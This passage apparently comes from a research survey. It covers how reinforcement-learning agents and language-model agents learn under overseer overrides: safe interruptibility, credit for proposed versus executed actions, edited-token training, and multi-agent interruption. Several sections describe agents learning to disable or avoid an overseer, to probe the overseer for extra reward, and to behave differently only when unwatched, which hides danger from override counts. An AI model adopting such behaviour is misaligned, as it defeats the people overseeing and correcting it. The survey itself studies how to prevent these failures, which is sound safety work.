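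Policy gradients don't fit any of the four objectives. Langlois and Everitt compared REINFORCE with other algorithms on a one-step task with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, where the overseer favours the actions the policy is least likely to propose. The evolution strategy earned 0.55 by mostly proposing the worst action. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always proposed the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its proposals between the two best actions and earned −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave the explanation to future work.

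### The argument for indifference

These results support an argument that crediting executed actions removes the motive to evade oversight. It has four premises:

1. The log credits each outcome to the executed action.
2. Every action still takes effect from time to time in every state.
3. The algorithm learns the values exactly.
4. An override swaps one action for another and changes nothing else about what happens next.

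If all four conditions hold, Q-learning converges to the values of a world without an overseer. In that world, disabling or avoiding the overseer gains the agent nothing, so it will not take even one extra step to do so.

The experiment with Rainbow tested the first premise. The tile froze the agent by making the environment carry out "up", into a wall, whatever action the agent had proposed. Rainbow ignored the interruptions only after the experimenters changed its code to record "up" instead of the proposed "left". Many training systems would need the same change, because most safety-filter methods train on the action the agent proposed, according to the survey by Krasowski and colleagues.

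Logging the executed action is not enough to stop an agent from learning to avoid being overridden. Empirical Sarsa logs the executed action and still learns to press the button, because its target includes the next action, which the overseer may have chosen. Multi-step returns also bring the overseer's choices into the target. Rainbow normally adds up the rewards of several executed steps before using its own estimate, but the experimenters switched this off because, with three-step returns, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. By the same reasoning, a standard Rainbow agent would probably learn to press the button, even though it logs only executed actions.

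The second premise conflicts with good oversight. Suppose the tile froze the agent every time instead of half the time. The entry for moving on from that tile with the interruption enabled would then keep its starting value, say 0, as with a road the courier is never allowed to drive. The agent would still reach the goal after pressing the button, so Q-learning would assign a higher value to pressing it. A perfectly reliable overseer thus restores the motive that executed-action credit was meant to remove, unless the starting values are high. In the simulation task, real actions got through only because the agent explored on a tenth of its steps and, with three actions to choose from, therefore failed to exploit the flaw in about 7% of simulations.

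Some restrictions do leave every action available. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, considers supervisors whose bans depend on how the agent reached a state. A robot on a grid that may not turn right twice in a row can still turn right in any square if it arrives there by another move. But if it may turn right only after going up twice, it can never turn right in the bottom two rows. Chen derives the exact condition under which such a ban preserves the best policy in deterministic, fully known environments. This helps with rules about sequences of actions, but not with an action that is dangerous every time.

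The third premise holds for tables of values in the limit of endless training. With less training, a small error can reverse the choice, because an indifferent agent's choice can depend on a small difference between values. In the off-switch grid, for example, an agent that ignores interruptions compares 42 with 38. Langlois and Everitt saw individual runs of Virtual Sarsa switch back and forth between pressing the button and leaving it alone, probably because they kept the learning rate fixed. The Rainbow result is encouraging evidence that a network can learn such a small difference, but it comes from a grid with a few dozen squares, and the experimenters removed the worst quarter of the 20 runs to reduce the variance.

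The fourth premise fails in the warehouse as first described, because people carry the robot indoors and none of the robot's own actions produces that movement. If the log records that the robot was fetching a box and ended up inside with nothing, the entry for fetching boxes falls to 0.5 even though the log is accurate. For the premise to hold, the override has to go through the robot's own motors, as an action the robot could have chosen itself. Cutting the power doesn't meet this condition, and neither does ending the episode at each override, as Wagener and colleagues do.

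When an agent has memory, that memory is part of its state, so an override also changes more than the current action. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, trained a simulated drone to cross airspace with up to ten other aircraft. Its network carries a summary of past observations from step to step, and during an override that summary records the results of actions the network didn't choose. Copying an interrupted drone's memory into an undisturbed one in the same situation raised later collisions by 4.6%. The researchers also flew each scenario twice, once with overrides and once without. The interrupted flight failed while the uninterrupted one succeeded in 48% of pairs with one 20-step override, compared with about 30% of pairs with four five-step overrides.

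### What indifference costs

Like the courier that learns from executed actions, an indifferent agent keeps proposing actions that the overseer blocks. In the simulation task, Q-learning got −2.6 instead of an honest 1.8. The overseer must also stay alert, because the agent repeats the forbidden proposal at every opportunity and will succeed as soon as the overseer fails to block it. In the Road Runner experiment by Saunders and colleagues, the agent eventually found situations that the blocker misjudged. An agent that keeps trying the same thing in new situations can find such errors without any motive to evade oversight.

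Orseau and Armstrong accept this drawback because they assume that the reward function is correct and that interruptions contain no information about the task. When the reward is wrong, an override may be the best evidence of what the designers wanted, and an indifferent agent discards it. The takeover methods in the previous section make the opposite assumption.

The agent is also indifferent to damage it does to itself. A Q-learning agent drinks the whisky because it values the rest of the route as if its actions would still take effect. A robot trained this way would not take care of a motor whose failure garbles its commands. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning can behave correctly in both grids if the log records the proposed action after the whisky and the executed action after an interruption. The designers must then decide in advance which replacements the agent should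 learn from.

An indifferent agent also does not protect its off switch. In the grid, it leaves the button alone because the detour adds four steps. If the button lay on the shortest route, the agent would press it in passing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers build override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent cannot tamper with them. This precaution is needed even if the agent has no motive to tamper.

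Frye and Feige (2019) avoid the problem in *PARENTING* by dropping the reward. Their network learns to predict which of two actions or short clips a human would prefer, so it can learn to leave the button alone because people prefer that. They report that the method solved the relevant gridworlds, but the test was easy because a program that always gave the right answer stood in for the human.

### Tests with deep networks since 2025

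No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to train deep networks on both kinds of log and measure which ones learn to evade the overseer. The Rainbow result from 2017 is still the closest. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) returns to the interruptibility grid with 50 runs per reward scheme, but uses tables of values instead of deep networks.

Conrad and colleagues train a modern network under overrides, using PPO and ignoring the policy's score on overridden steps. Their critic still learns from what happens during an override, so proposals made before the override can be penalized for it. In principle, the policy could learn to avoid situations that lead to overrides, but the overrides in training began at random times, so the drone could do nothing to avoid them.

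In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) gives small networks the chance to disable their overseer. The network earns a reward for each step it spends on its own task and another for bringing water to people who ask. In one arrangement, a harmful proposal ends the network's run, so it earns no further reward. Balogh calculates that the network will then keep the overseer only if the reward for serving a request is at least 0.82 times the reward for a step of its own task. With rewards of 3 for a request and 6 for a step, the ratio was 0.5, and the networks frequently switched off the overseer in all five training runs of each version.

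In the other arrangement, the overseer corrected the mistake and the run continued. These networks almost never disabled the overseer, but they didn't learn to bring water either, because the overseer brought it for them. The contrast fits the fourth premise, since an override that ends the run changes far more than one action. Balogh doesn't compare crediting the proposed action with crediting the executed one, and computes the gradients from an exact model of a tiny world.

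An agent can also appear indifferent for reasons unrelated to its values. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models a text version of the off-switch grid without training them on it. One of them, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored 41.27 on the hidden safety measure, close to the maximum. In its written reasoning, it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect, and it took being frozen there as a sign that it had picked the object up. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning on four of the other grids, but not on this one.

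## When the agent is a language model

Çağatan and Zhao tested language models that chose moves in a grid, but most language-model agents act by writing. A model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is an action drawn from probabilities that the model computes from all the text so far. The tokens make up reasoning, messages and *tool calls*, which are commands that other software carries out, such as searching the web or deleting a file.

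A filter may rewrite one argument of a command, a monitor may reject an answer and have the model sample another, a user may edit a draft, and software may force certain words into the output. *MENTOR* (2026) shields tool-using agents in two ways. Its prompt shield blocks a forbidden call and returns the rule it broke and a suggested replacement, so this override is not silent. Its token shield changes the next-token probabilities while the model writes a tool's name and arguments, much as action masking limits a robot's choices in advance.

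Some silent overrides have nothing to do with safety. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes training through a *harness*, the software that manages an agent's tools and context. A program between the model and the harness may repair broken syntax in a tool call or rewrite the call in a standard form. The tool then receives text that differs from what the model sampled, and the changed version later appears in the model's history.

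### Which tokens receive gradient

The record of a run mixes tokens that the model wrote with tokens from elsewhere, such as search results and error messages. For a run of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the usual policy-gradient estimate is

$$\sum_{t} m_t\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is all the text before token $t$ and $A$ is the advantage of the run. The *mask* $m_t$ is 1 for tokens that count in the update and 0 for the others. Many trainers use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a relative of PPO without a critic. It samples several runs of the same task and sets $A$ to the run's reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the standard deviation.

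*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives the standard rule that only tokens the policy produced should count toward the loss. Without a mask that excludes the other tokens, a successful search would train the model to predict the search engine's output as if the model had chosen it. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports large gradient spikes when the environment returns unexpected text and no mask is used. The inserted tokens still influence learning, because the model reads them and they affect the reward its own tokens receive.

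The rule is harder to apply than it looks, because harnesses exchange text while training needs the exact tokens the model sampled. In an example from He and colleagues, a model writes "having" as the tokens "h" and "aving", and the software later splits the same word into "hav" and "ing". The trainer would then credit tokens the model did not sample. *AT²PO* (2026) traces unstable training of a search agent mainly to this mismatch and removes the mismatch by storing the original tokens.

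He et al. require each recorded response to stay paired with the prompt the model saw when writing it. If a program repairs a tool call, the trainer uses proposed-action credit: it credits the original tokens at that step and uses the repaired call as context for the next one. Putting the original call back into the later history would be a mistake, since the model chose its next step after reading the repaired one. Training becomes less efficient because the trainer can no longer treat the whole run as one continuous text. In their coding-agent training, where summaries and subagents also break up the history, only 36% of runs remained continuous.

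### One changed argument

Suppose an agent writes a command to delete temporary files. Only the folder name varies, and the agent writes "data" with probability 0.8 and "tmp" with probability 0.2. Deleting "tmp" completes the task and gives a reward of 1, while deleting "data" gives 0. A filter catches half of the attempts to delete "data" and silently changes the argument to "tmp". The average reward is therefore 0.6, so a successful run has an advantage of 0.4 and a failed run has an advantage of −0.6, without dividing by the standard deviation.

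The table follows the gradient with respect to the log-odds of writing "tmp". The score is $+0.8$ for "tmp" and $-0.2$ for "data".

| Run | Probability | Advantage | Original token | Edited token | Edited step masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "tmp" | 0.2 | +0.4 | +0.064 | +0.064 | +0.064 |
| Writes "data", filter changes it | 0.4 | +0.4 | −0.032 | +0.128 | 0 |
| Writes "data", filter misses it | 0.4 | −0.6 | +0.048 | +0.048 | +0.048 |
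| Total | | | **+0.080** | **+0.240** | **+0.112** |

Crediting the original token gives 0.080, the true gradient under this filter. Each edited run makes "data" more probable because the run succeeded, but the runs that the filter missed outweigh that effect. If the filter caught every attempt, all runs would succeed and every advantage would be zero, so none of the three records would change the model. The model would keep writing "data" four times in five and would need the filter permanently.

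Crediting the edited token teaches "tmp" three times as fast as the true gradient does, which helps here because the edit was good. But a safe edit can also be useless. If the filter replaced "data" with the name of an empty folder, the task would fail, and the negative advantage would make that name less probable. Through the same executed-action bias as in the courier's gradient, the other options would become more probable, and "data" would gain the most because it started with the highest probability.

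Masking the edited step avoids both effects but discards evidence. If the mask covers the whole command, the model gets no credit for deciding to delete something. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026), which trains control policies rather than language models, warns that a policy trained with this masking can stay unreliable in the states that trigger interventions. The usual remedy is to add a loss term that trains the policy to imitate the intervention.

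The edited-token column assumes that the trainer divides by the probability the model gave to "tmp", 0.2, so the ratio of new to old probability in PPO and GRPO starts at 1. But the filter wrote "tmp" with certainty. If the trainer divides by the filter's probability of 1 instead, the ratio starts at 0.2 and the update from that token shrinks to a fifth. For an edit that the model would have written one time in a thousand, the update shrinks to a thousandth. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) calls this "gradient starvation" and points out that the most informative tokens are often the ones the model finds improbable. *MOER* (2026), which mixes expert text into training, describes setting an unknown expert's probability to 1 as standard practice.

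### Training on the rewritten step

*Rollout-Time Intervention* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba, describes the closest published case to silent replacement. When every run in a group has failed, the agent tries the task again while a second copy of the model, which can see the evaluation criteria, looks for errors that would make the run fail. A third copy, instructed to act as a "silent calibrator", rewrites the faulty step in the agent's own style, and a fourth rejects rewrites that give away the answer. The agent continues from the rewritten step as if it had written that step itself. If the run succeeds, it replaces one of the failed runs in the training data.

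The method trains on the edited tokens, using the probabilities that the agent's model assigns them given only the visible history. It discards any rewrite whose *perplexity* exceeds 5, which means that the text was less predictable to the model, on average, than a choice among five equally likely tokens. It also gives more weight to tokens to which the corrector assigned a much higher probability than the agent did.

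The table shows the percentage of tasks that an 8-billion-parameter model solved in one attempt. In one benchmark the agent plans routes with map tools, and in the other it helps telephone customers.

| Training | Navigation | Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no edits | 35.3 | 36.8 |
| Full method | 57.3 | 61.4 |
| Without extra weight on key tokens | 55.3 | 60.5 |
| Without the perplexity limit | 50.0 | 54.4 |
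| Without the check on rewrites | 26.0 | 38.6 |

The check on rewrites matters most because a corrector that has seen the answer can write a step the agent could not derive. On the navigation task, training on such steps gave worse results than using no edits. A robot has the same problem when it learns to copy a driver's swerve but can't see the obstacle the driver avoided.

The agent's success rate before any intervention also rose during training, so it did not merely come to rely on the edits. But these overrides all helped the agent toward its reward, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an overseer blocks a command that would have earned a high reward. It also doesn't include a version that credits the original step or masks the edited one.

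Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *MInTRL*, compare two ways of crediting the edited text. A judge reads the model's output in chunks, cuts it off at the first faulty step, writes up to 64 replacement tokens and hands control back. Training then fits the probability of the whole run to its advantage:

$$\Bigl(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-A\Bigr)^2 .$$

There is no importance weight. For tokens that the model wrote, the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ uses the model's own probabilities from before the update. For the judge's tokens, one version also uses those probabilities, and the other uses a constant log-probability. Suppose the model gave an inserted token a log-probability of −7 and the constant is −2. The second version then sets the target for the run's log-probability 5 higher than the first version does, whatever the reward, so it partly trains the model to imitate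 the judge.

| Model and task | GRPO | Model's own probabilities | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 17.74 | 29.62 | 35.45 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, code | 47.01 | 55.63 | 61.95 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 52.71 | 51.18 | 55.73 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 65.83 | 71.89 | 72.63 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct correcting itself, mathematics | 47.26 | 52.29 | 48.47 |

The scores are average percentages of correct answers. Those in the first four rows come from whichever saved version of each model did best on these same benchmarks, which inflates the scores for every method. The constant helps most when a weak model learns from a stronger judge whose tokens the weak model considers improbable. When the judge was the same model with extra information, using the model's own probabilities worked better.

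Gains peaked when the judge wrote about 2 to 4% of the tokens, and the model did worse with heavy editing than with no editing. A stronger corrector is not reliably better. In the Alibaba experiments, a 9-billion-parameter model learned more from its own corrections than from those of a 397-billion-parameter model, whose text was further from what the smaller model would write.

In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ask which parts of a corrected run a model should imitate. Their model compares its failed solution to a mathematics problem with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a replacement for it. They tested this on 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times each. With 32 attempts per problem, the model solved 80 when it continued from the replacement step and 29 when it continued from the wrong one. They then trained copies of the model on different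 parts of the corrected solutions and tested each copy on 235 problems.

| Text imitated | Problems solved | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps before the error, and the replacement | 202 | 7.71 |
| The same, including replacements that never led to a correct answer | 196 | 5.06 |
| The replacement only | 162 | 2.87 |
| The whole corrected solution | 111 | 2.31 |

Imitating the replacement alone did worse, probably because the trained model then reaches different situations, where the replacement no longer fits. Adding the continuation did the most harm, even though the model had written it. Yang and colleagues suggest that copying one successful ending makes the model less likely to explore others. A trainer who credits an edited step must therefore also decide whether to train on the text around it.

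A language model makes the corrections in all three studies, so none of them measures how people would correct an agent's steps. The term "rollout intervention" can be misleading, because *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses it for choosing where to branch a run and how randomly to sample. The agent's own model still generates every token in those runs.

### Edits by users

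Users often correct writing assistants and coding agents, and the software can keep both the original and the corrected version. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) introduces CIPHER, an algorithm that uses these edits without training the model. CIPHER infers a description of the user's preference from the edits and uses it to generate the next response. It beat the comparison methods on two tasks, with GPT-4 simulating the user.

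Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, do train the model. They read each edit in three ways, which correspond closely to the record formats for robots:

- as a preference for the edited text over the original, which uses both versions;
- as a correct answer to imitate, which credits only the edited text;
- as a cost charged to the original response, which works like an override penalty.

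They prove that the best choice depends on the user, the data and the class of models. A method that combined all three options did better than any one alone on two tasks adapted from the 2024 paper, and it adjusted to users who edited differently at test time.

This is the closest thing to a comparison of record formats on language models, but it covers only single responses, where the edit itself is the feedback. In the folder example, the agent continues after the edit and receives a task reward later. Krasowski and colleagues compared their four formats on control tasks, but no study seems to have compared original-token credit, edited-token credit and masking on a language model in this situation.

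### Teachers that grade or replace steps

In *on-policy distillation*, a stronger model grades the agent's text without changing it. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of a training system, explains that the student generates a response and the teacher then reports how likely it would have been to choose each of the student's tokens. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this version, which scores only the sampled token, the most common. The reward for a token $y_t$ is

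$$\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t}).$$

If the student gives "data" a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the reward for writing "data" is $\log(0.1/0.8)$, or about −2.1. Nothing replaces the token, so there is only one action to credit. The student learns that "data" was a poor choice, but the command will still delete the folder unless someone stops it.

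*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) distinguishes two objectives that share this name. The first treats the log-ratios as rewards for the whole response, so the update to an early token also depends on the tokens that follow it. The second trains the student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at each position, ignoring how the choice of token affects later ones. Both train on text the student wrote, which avoids the compounding errors of behavioral cloning.

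Masking can damage a language model's tool use. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) removed the teacher's signal from part or all of each tool call the student made. The tools require JSON. When the mask covered only the markers that open and close a call, 4,424 of 15,441 complete calls contained invalid JSON. When it covered the whole call, 33 of 11,905 did. In another test, the trainer dropped all the feedback that would have made tokens less probable. After 20 updates, the model made 8,573 well-formed calls on a benchmark, and 7,531 of them were to tools that did not exist. A trainer who masks every tool call that a filter has repaired may lose some of the same corrective feedback, though nobody has tested that directly.

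Other methods let the teacher act. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) picks the student or the teacher at random to take each turn. The teacher labels every turn, and the student trains on those labels regardless of which of them acted, as in DAgger for robots. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the teacher takes over at a random turn of a software task and finishes it without being told that another model wrote the earlier steps.

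*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) criticizes DAgger for needing a label at every step, when many actions can be judged right or wrong only later, and for trusting a teacher who also makes mistakes. In its method, the teacher corrects only the first error, and the student continues from there. In *UOPD* (2026), the teacher corrects turns where the student is uncertain. On ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, the scheduled share of corrected turns fell from 30% to 5% during training. The actual share also fell, but mostly because of the schedule, so the decline isn't evidence that the student needed less help.

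### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Language-model training has a mismatch between proposed and executed actions even when nobody oversees the agent. One program, built for speed, samples the text, and another computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers and order their calculations differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. The tokens therefore come from a policy slightly different from the one being trained. Nothing replaces a token once the model has sampled it, so this only resembles an override, but it shows how much harm a wrong probability can do.

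Most differences between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities are tiny. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes rare tokens that the sampler gave a probability above 0.4 and the trainer gave about 0.01, and finds that a few of them, or even one, often cause a sequence to collapse. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of the differences by using a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. A 30-billion-parameter model reached a reward of 0.753 with this sampler, whereas with an ordinary sampler the reward peaked at 0.574 and then fell to 0.255.

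The same paper tests which old probability to use in the PPO ratio. Recomputing it in the trainer treats the token as the trainer's own, much as the Alibaba method treats an edited token as the agent's own. When a smaller model was trained with GRPO using the recomputed probability, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 and later to nearly zero. Using the sampler's reported probability avoided the final collapse, but the reward still dropped to about 0.4, compared with 0.93 when the sampler matched the trainer. Using the correct old probability is not enough, because the gradient still improves the trainer's version of the policy rather than the version that acts. In a check on early updates, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction.

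Training on edited steps probably still works despite a much larger mismatch because there are few edits and a filter removes the least probable ones, whereas numerical errors can affect any token in any run.

The most common remedy is truncated importance sampling, which gives each token a capped importance weight. A newer one, *score centering*, subtracts the average score under the sampler. That average is not zero, which was also true for the courier that credited executed actions. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, tested both remedies on a small model that learned arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps. They used two samplers, one that stored its model weights in a compressed 8-bit format and one that kept the initial weights throughout. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The untrained model scored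 8.2, and ordinary on-policy training reached 46.5.

| Correction | Compressed sampler | Outdated sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |

Compression adds an error that stays about the same size, and either correction handles it. An outdated sampler falls further behind with every update, and the error left after correction feeds into the next update. On a larger model, importance weighting began to fail at step 11, when a few tokens with large weights dominated the average. Li and colleagues recommend copying the model's current parameters to the sampler at that point. *Beyond Precision* (2026) likewise finds that importance weights sometimes only postpone a collapse.

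Like the importance weights in the courier's case, these remedies are meant to remove the influence of whatever picked the action, so they would not recover the value of a proposal under an overseer. For the courier with two roads, score centering changes the estimated gradient from −0.25 to 1.125, whatever the baseline. This corrects the sign, but the size matches neither the gradient with the overseer (0.75) nor the gradient without one (1.5).

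A weight on each token also corrects only part of the mismatch. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it corrects the choice of the next token but not how often the preceding text occurs. In the folder example, the agent would delete "tmp" on 20% of runs by itself, but it does so on 60% with the filter. Everything the model writes after that command keeps its full weight, so what follows the deletion counts three times as much in training as it would without the filter.

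## Whether to tell the agent

Penalties, importance weights and several other remedies need a record of which actions the overseer replaced. The trainer uses this record, but the agent may never receive information about the overrides. An engineer can also add this information to the agent's inputs, either after an override or before the agent chooses an action.

### Who finds out, and when

Telling the trainer about overrides requires one extra field in the log and has few drawbacks. But the field can't make the policy respond to individual overrides, because a policy whose inputs are the same with and without oversight has to behave the same way in both cases.

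Telling the agent after an override helps if it still has decisions to make. Suppose the courier passes ten junctions a day, and the overseer flips the coin once each morning to decide whether to block the fast road all day or not at all. A courier that is told about overrides can propose the fast road at the first junction and switch to the back street if the overseer blocks it. It earns 100 on open days and $4+9\times 8=76$ on blocked days, an average of 88. If its inputs reveal neither the override nor the road it drove, its best plan is to take the back street every time, for 80. But the courier gains the extra 8 points by testing the overseer every morning, which is undesirable if the overseer has a good reason to block the road.

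Telling the agent beforehand changes the original example, in which a coin is flipped once per run. A courier that knows the result takes the fast road when it is free and the back street when it isn't, so it earns 10 half the time and 8 the other half.

| Courier | Average reward | Runs on the fast road | Runs with an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told, credits proposals | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Not told, credits executed actions | 7 | 50% | 50% |
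| Told beforehand | 9 | 50% | 0% |

The extra reward comes entirely from behaving differently under oversight. That is fine if the overseer blocks the road because of roadworks. But if the road is dangerous and the overseer can watch only half the runs, the informed courier takes it only on the runs that nobody is watching. A developer who judged safety by the number of overrides would see none, although the informed courier drives the dangerous road as often as the uninformed one that the overseer had to keep stopping. *AI Safety Gridworlds* calls for the same behaviour with and without the supervisor for this reason.

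Advance notice is most useful when the override is a fact to plan around. A robot that knows about a nightly shutdown can put down what it is carrying first. For notice to help, the agent also needs a suitable way of assigning credit. If the informed courier credits executed actions and keeps separate entries for free and blocked runs, the fast road's entry for blocked runs never changes. If that entry starts at 12, the courier will keep proposing the fast road and earn 7 on average, as it would without notice.

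An agent can learn to take the overseer into account even if nobody tells it about the overseer. Langlois and Everitt point out that an algorithm that never observes the rule for changing actions can still learn a policy that depends on it, because the rule affects the data. The courier that credits proposals, for example, moved to the back street even though nobody had told it about the coin. Keeping quiet only prevents the agent from distinguishing supervised runs from unsupervised ones.

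### Several agents learning at once

An agent can also learn from overrides of another agent's actions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose a little for following too closely. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but he fears a collision and doesn't brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob never overrides his own car, but it learns to follow too closely because Adam then doesn't brake. If it later snows and Adam needs to slow down, he can't do so safely.

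A small game shows how the learning goes wrong. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match. Each uses Q-learning on its own executed actions and doesn't see the other's. Suppose the second agent prefers 0 but chooses at random on a fifth of its steps, so it plays 0 on 90% of them. The first agent then values 0 at 0.9 and 1 at 0.1. If an operator forces the second agent to play 1 on half of all steps, it plays 0 only 45% of the time. The first agent's values become 0.45 and 0.55, and it switches to 1, even though its log of its own actions was accurate throughout.

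El Mhamdi and colleagues use this game to prove that independent Q-learners are not safely interruptible, even though a single Q-learner is. Their proof uses a new definition, *dynamic safe interruptibility*, because Orseau and Armstrong's definition compares the agent with an optimal policy, and in a group the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do. The new definition requires that agents keep trying every action in every state, and that interruptions not change what an agent learns from a given action in a given state. Agents that see everyone's actions can meet both conditions by learning a value for each combination of actions, but ten agents with two choices each already have 1,024 combinations.

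Independent learners can also meet the conditions if they receive a signal after each step showing whether an operator interrupted any agent. The learning rule then discards every interrupted step. In the matching game, the second agent plays 0 on 90% of the remaining steps, and the first agent's values return to 0.9 and 0.1. The signal affects only the updates, not the choice of action, so by the distinction above it counts as information for the trainer.

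Dropping steps discards a lot of data. If operators interrupt each of ten agents independently on 10% of steps, only 35% of the steps remain. The guarantee also covers only individual updates. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that interruptions can still make some states more common in the data, and so push the group toward one of several stable outcomes.

### When dropping steps causes bias

Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted histories is likely to bias learning, citing an example in a short post, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*. In a version with the courier, suppose the fast road has a traffic jam on half of all runs, and the courier discovers it only after setting off. It earns 10 on a clear run and 4 in a jam, so without an overseer the fast road is worth 7 on average, less than the back street's 8. Now suppose an overseer recalls the courier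 whenever it meets the jam, and the trainer deletes those runs. Only the clear runs remain, so the courier learns that the fast road is worth 10. It then takes the fast road every time, and on half its runs it meets the jam and is recalled.

Deleting the overridden runs in the coin-flip example also gave a value of 10, which was correct there because driving the fast road earned 10. The coin was unrelated to traffic, so the remaining runs were a fair sample. A jam, however, both lowers the reward and triggers the override, so deleting the overridden runs removes the bad outcomes.

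The bias doesn't require an overseer who always steps in. If the overseer recalls the robot from a jam with probability $q$, the surviving runs give the fast road a value of

$$\frac{10+4(1-q)}{2-q},$$

which exceeds 8 whenever $q$ is above one half.

The proof by El Mhamdi and colleagues avoids this problem because, in their model, the decision to interrupt comes before the outcome of the step and doesn't depend on it. They cite the same post as a case where dropping data goes wrong. A trainer can often satisfy their condition by dropping less. In the courier's case, the trainer would treat the jam as its own state, keep the step that led into it, and drop only the step on which the overseer acted. As long as the overseer sometimes lets the robot sit through the jam, the robot learns that the jam is worth 4 and the fast road 7.

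This is harder with human overseers, who often take over because they see something starting to go wrong. If the log doesn't record what they saw, deleting their takeovers tends to make the robot's choices look better than they were.

### Agents that read their own history

Language models, and robots whose networks have memory, take their past actions as input, so a false record can mislead them while they are acting as well as during training. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the error with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on records of the expert, but not told where the prize was, learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty, although the true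 chance is one half.

The model has treated its own action as an *observation*, and so as evidence of what the person choosing knew. It should have treated the action as an *intervention*, written $do(a)$, which affects what happens next but reveals nothing about what was already true. For a hidden fact $\theta$, an action $a$ and an outcome $o$, the two ways of updating are

$$\begin{aligned}
P(\theta\mid a,o)&\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a),\\
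P(\theta\mid do(a),o)&\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).
\end{aligned}$$

The factor $P(a\mid\theta)$ is the evidence from the choice itself, and the second formula leaves it out.

When an agent treats its own action as evidence, the resulting update can outweigh real evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulate a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If an imitator treats its own pull as an observation, the pull multiplies the odds that this arm is the best, compared with any other arm, by $0.6/0.1=6$. If the arm then doesn't pay out, the odds are multiplied by $0.25/0.75$, or one third, so they still double after a pull that earned nothing. In three sample runs of 20 rounds, this imitator settled on a wrong arm twice, while an imitator that treated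 its pulls as interventions found the best arm in all three.

An override adds a difficulty, because an informed overseer's action *is* evidence. Ortega and colleagues consider a sentence in which a person supplies the first word, a language model generates the second, and the person then forces the third. The model should treat the person's words as observations and its own word as an intervention. If it can't tell them apart, no single rule for past actions is right. Treating them all as interventions ignores what the overseer knew, while treating them all as observations gives the model's guesses as much weight as the overseer's corrections. The agent needs a label showing who chose each action, which is a strong reason to tell it about an override afterwards.

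When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also appears to send a copy to the senses. Ortega and colleagues mention the hypothesis that this is why people can't tickle themselves. An agent could likewise keep a copy of each action it proposes, compare it with the action executed, and notice when the overseer has replaced it.

How much the missing label matters depends on the task. According to *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), the false inference is large when most of the evidence about the hidden fact comes from the expert's decisions, and small when most of it comes from how the environment responds.

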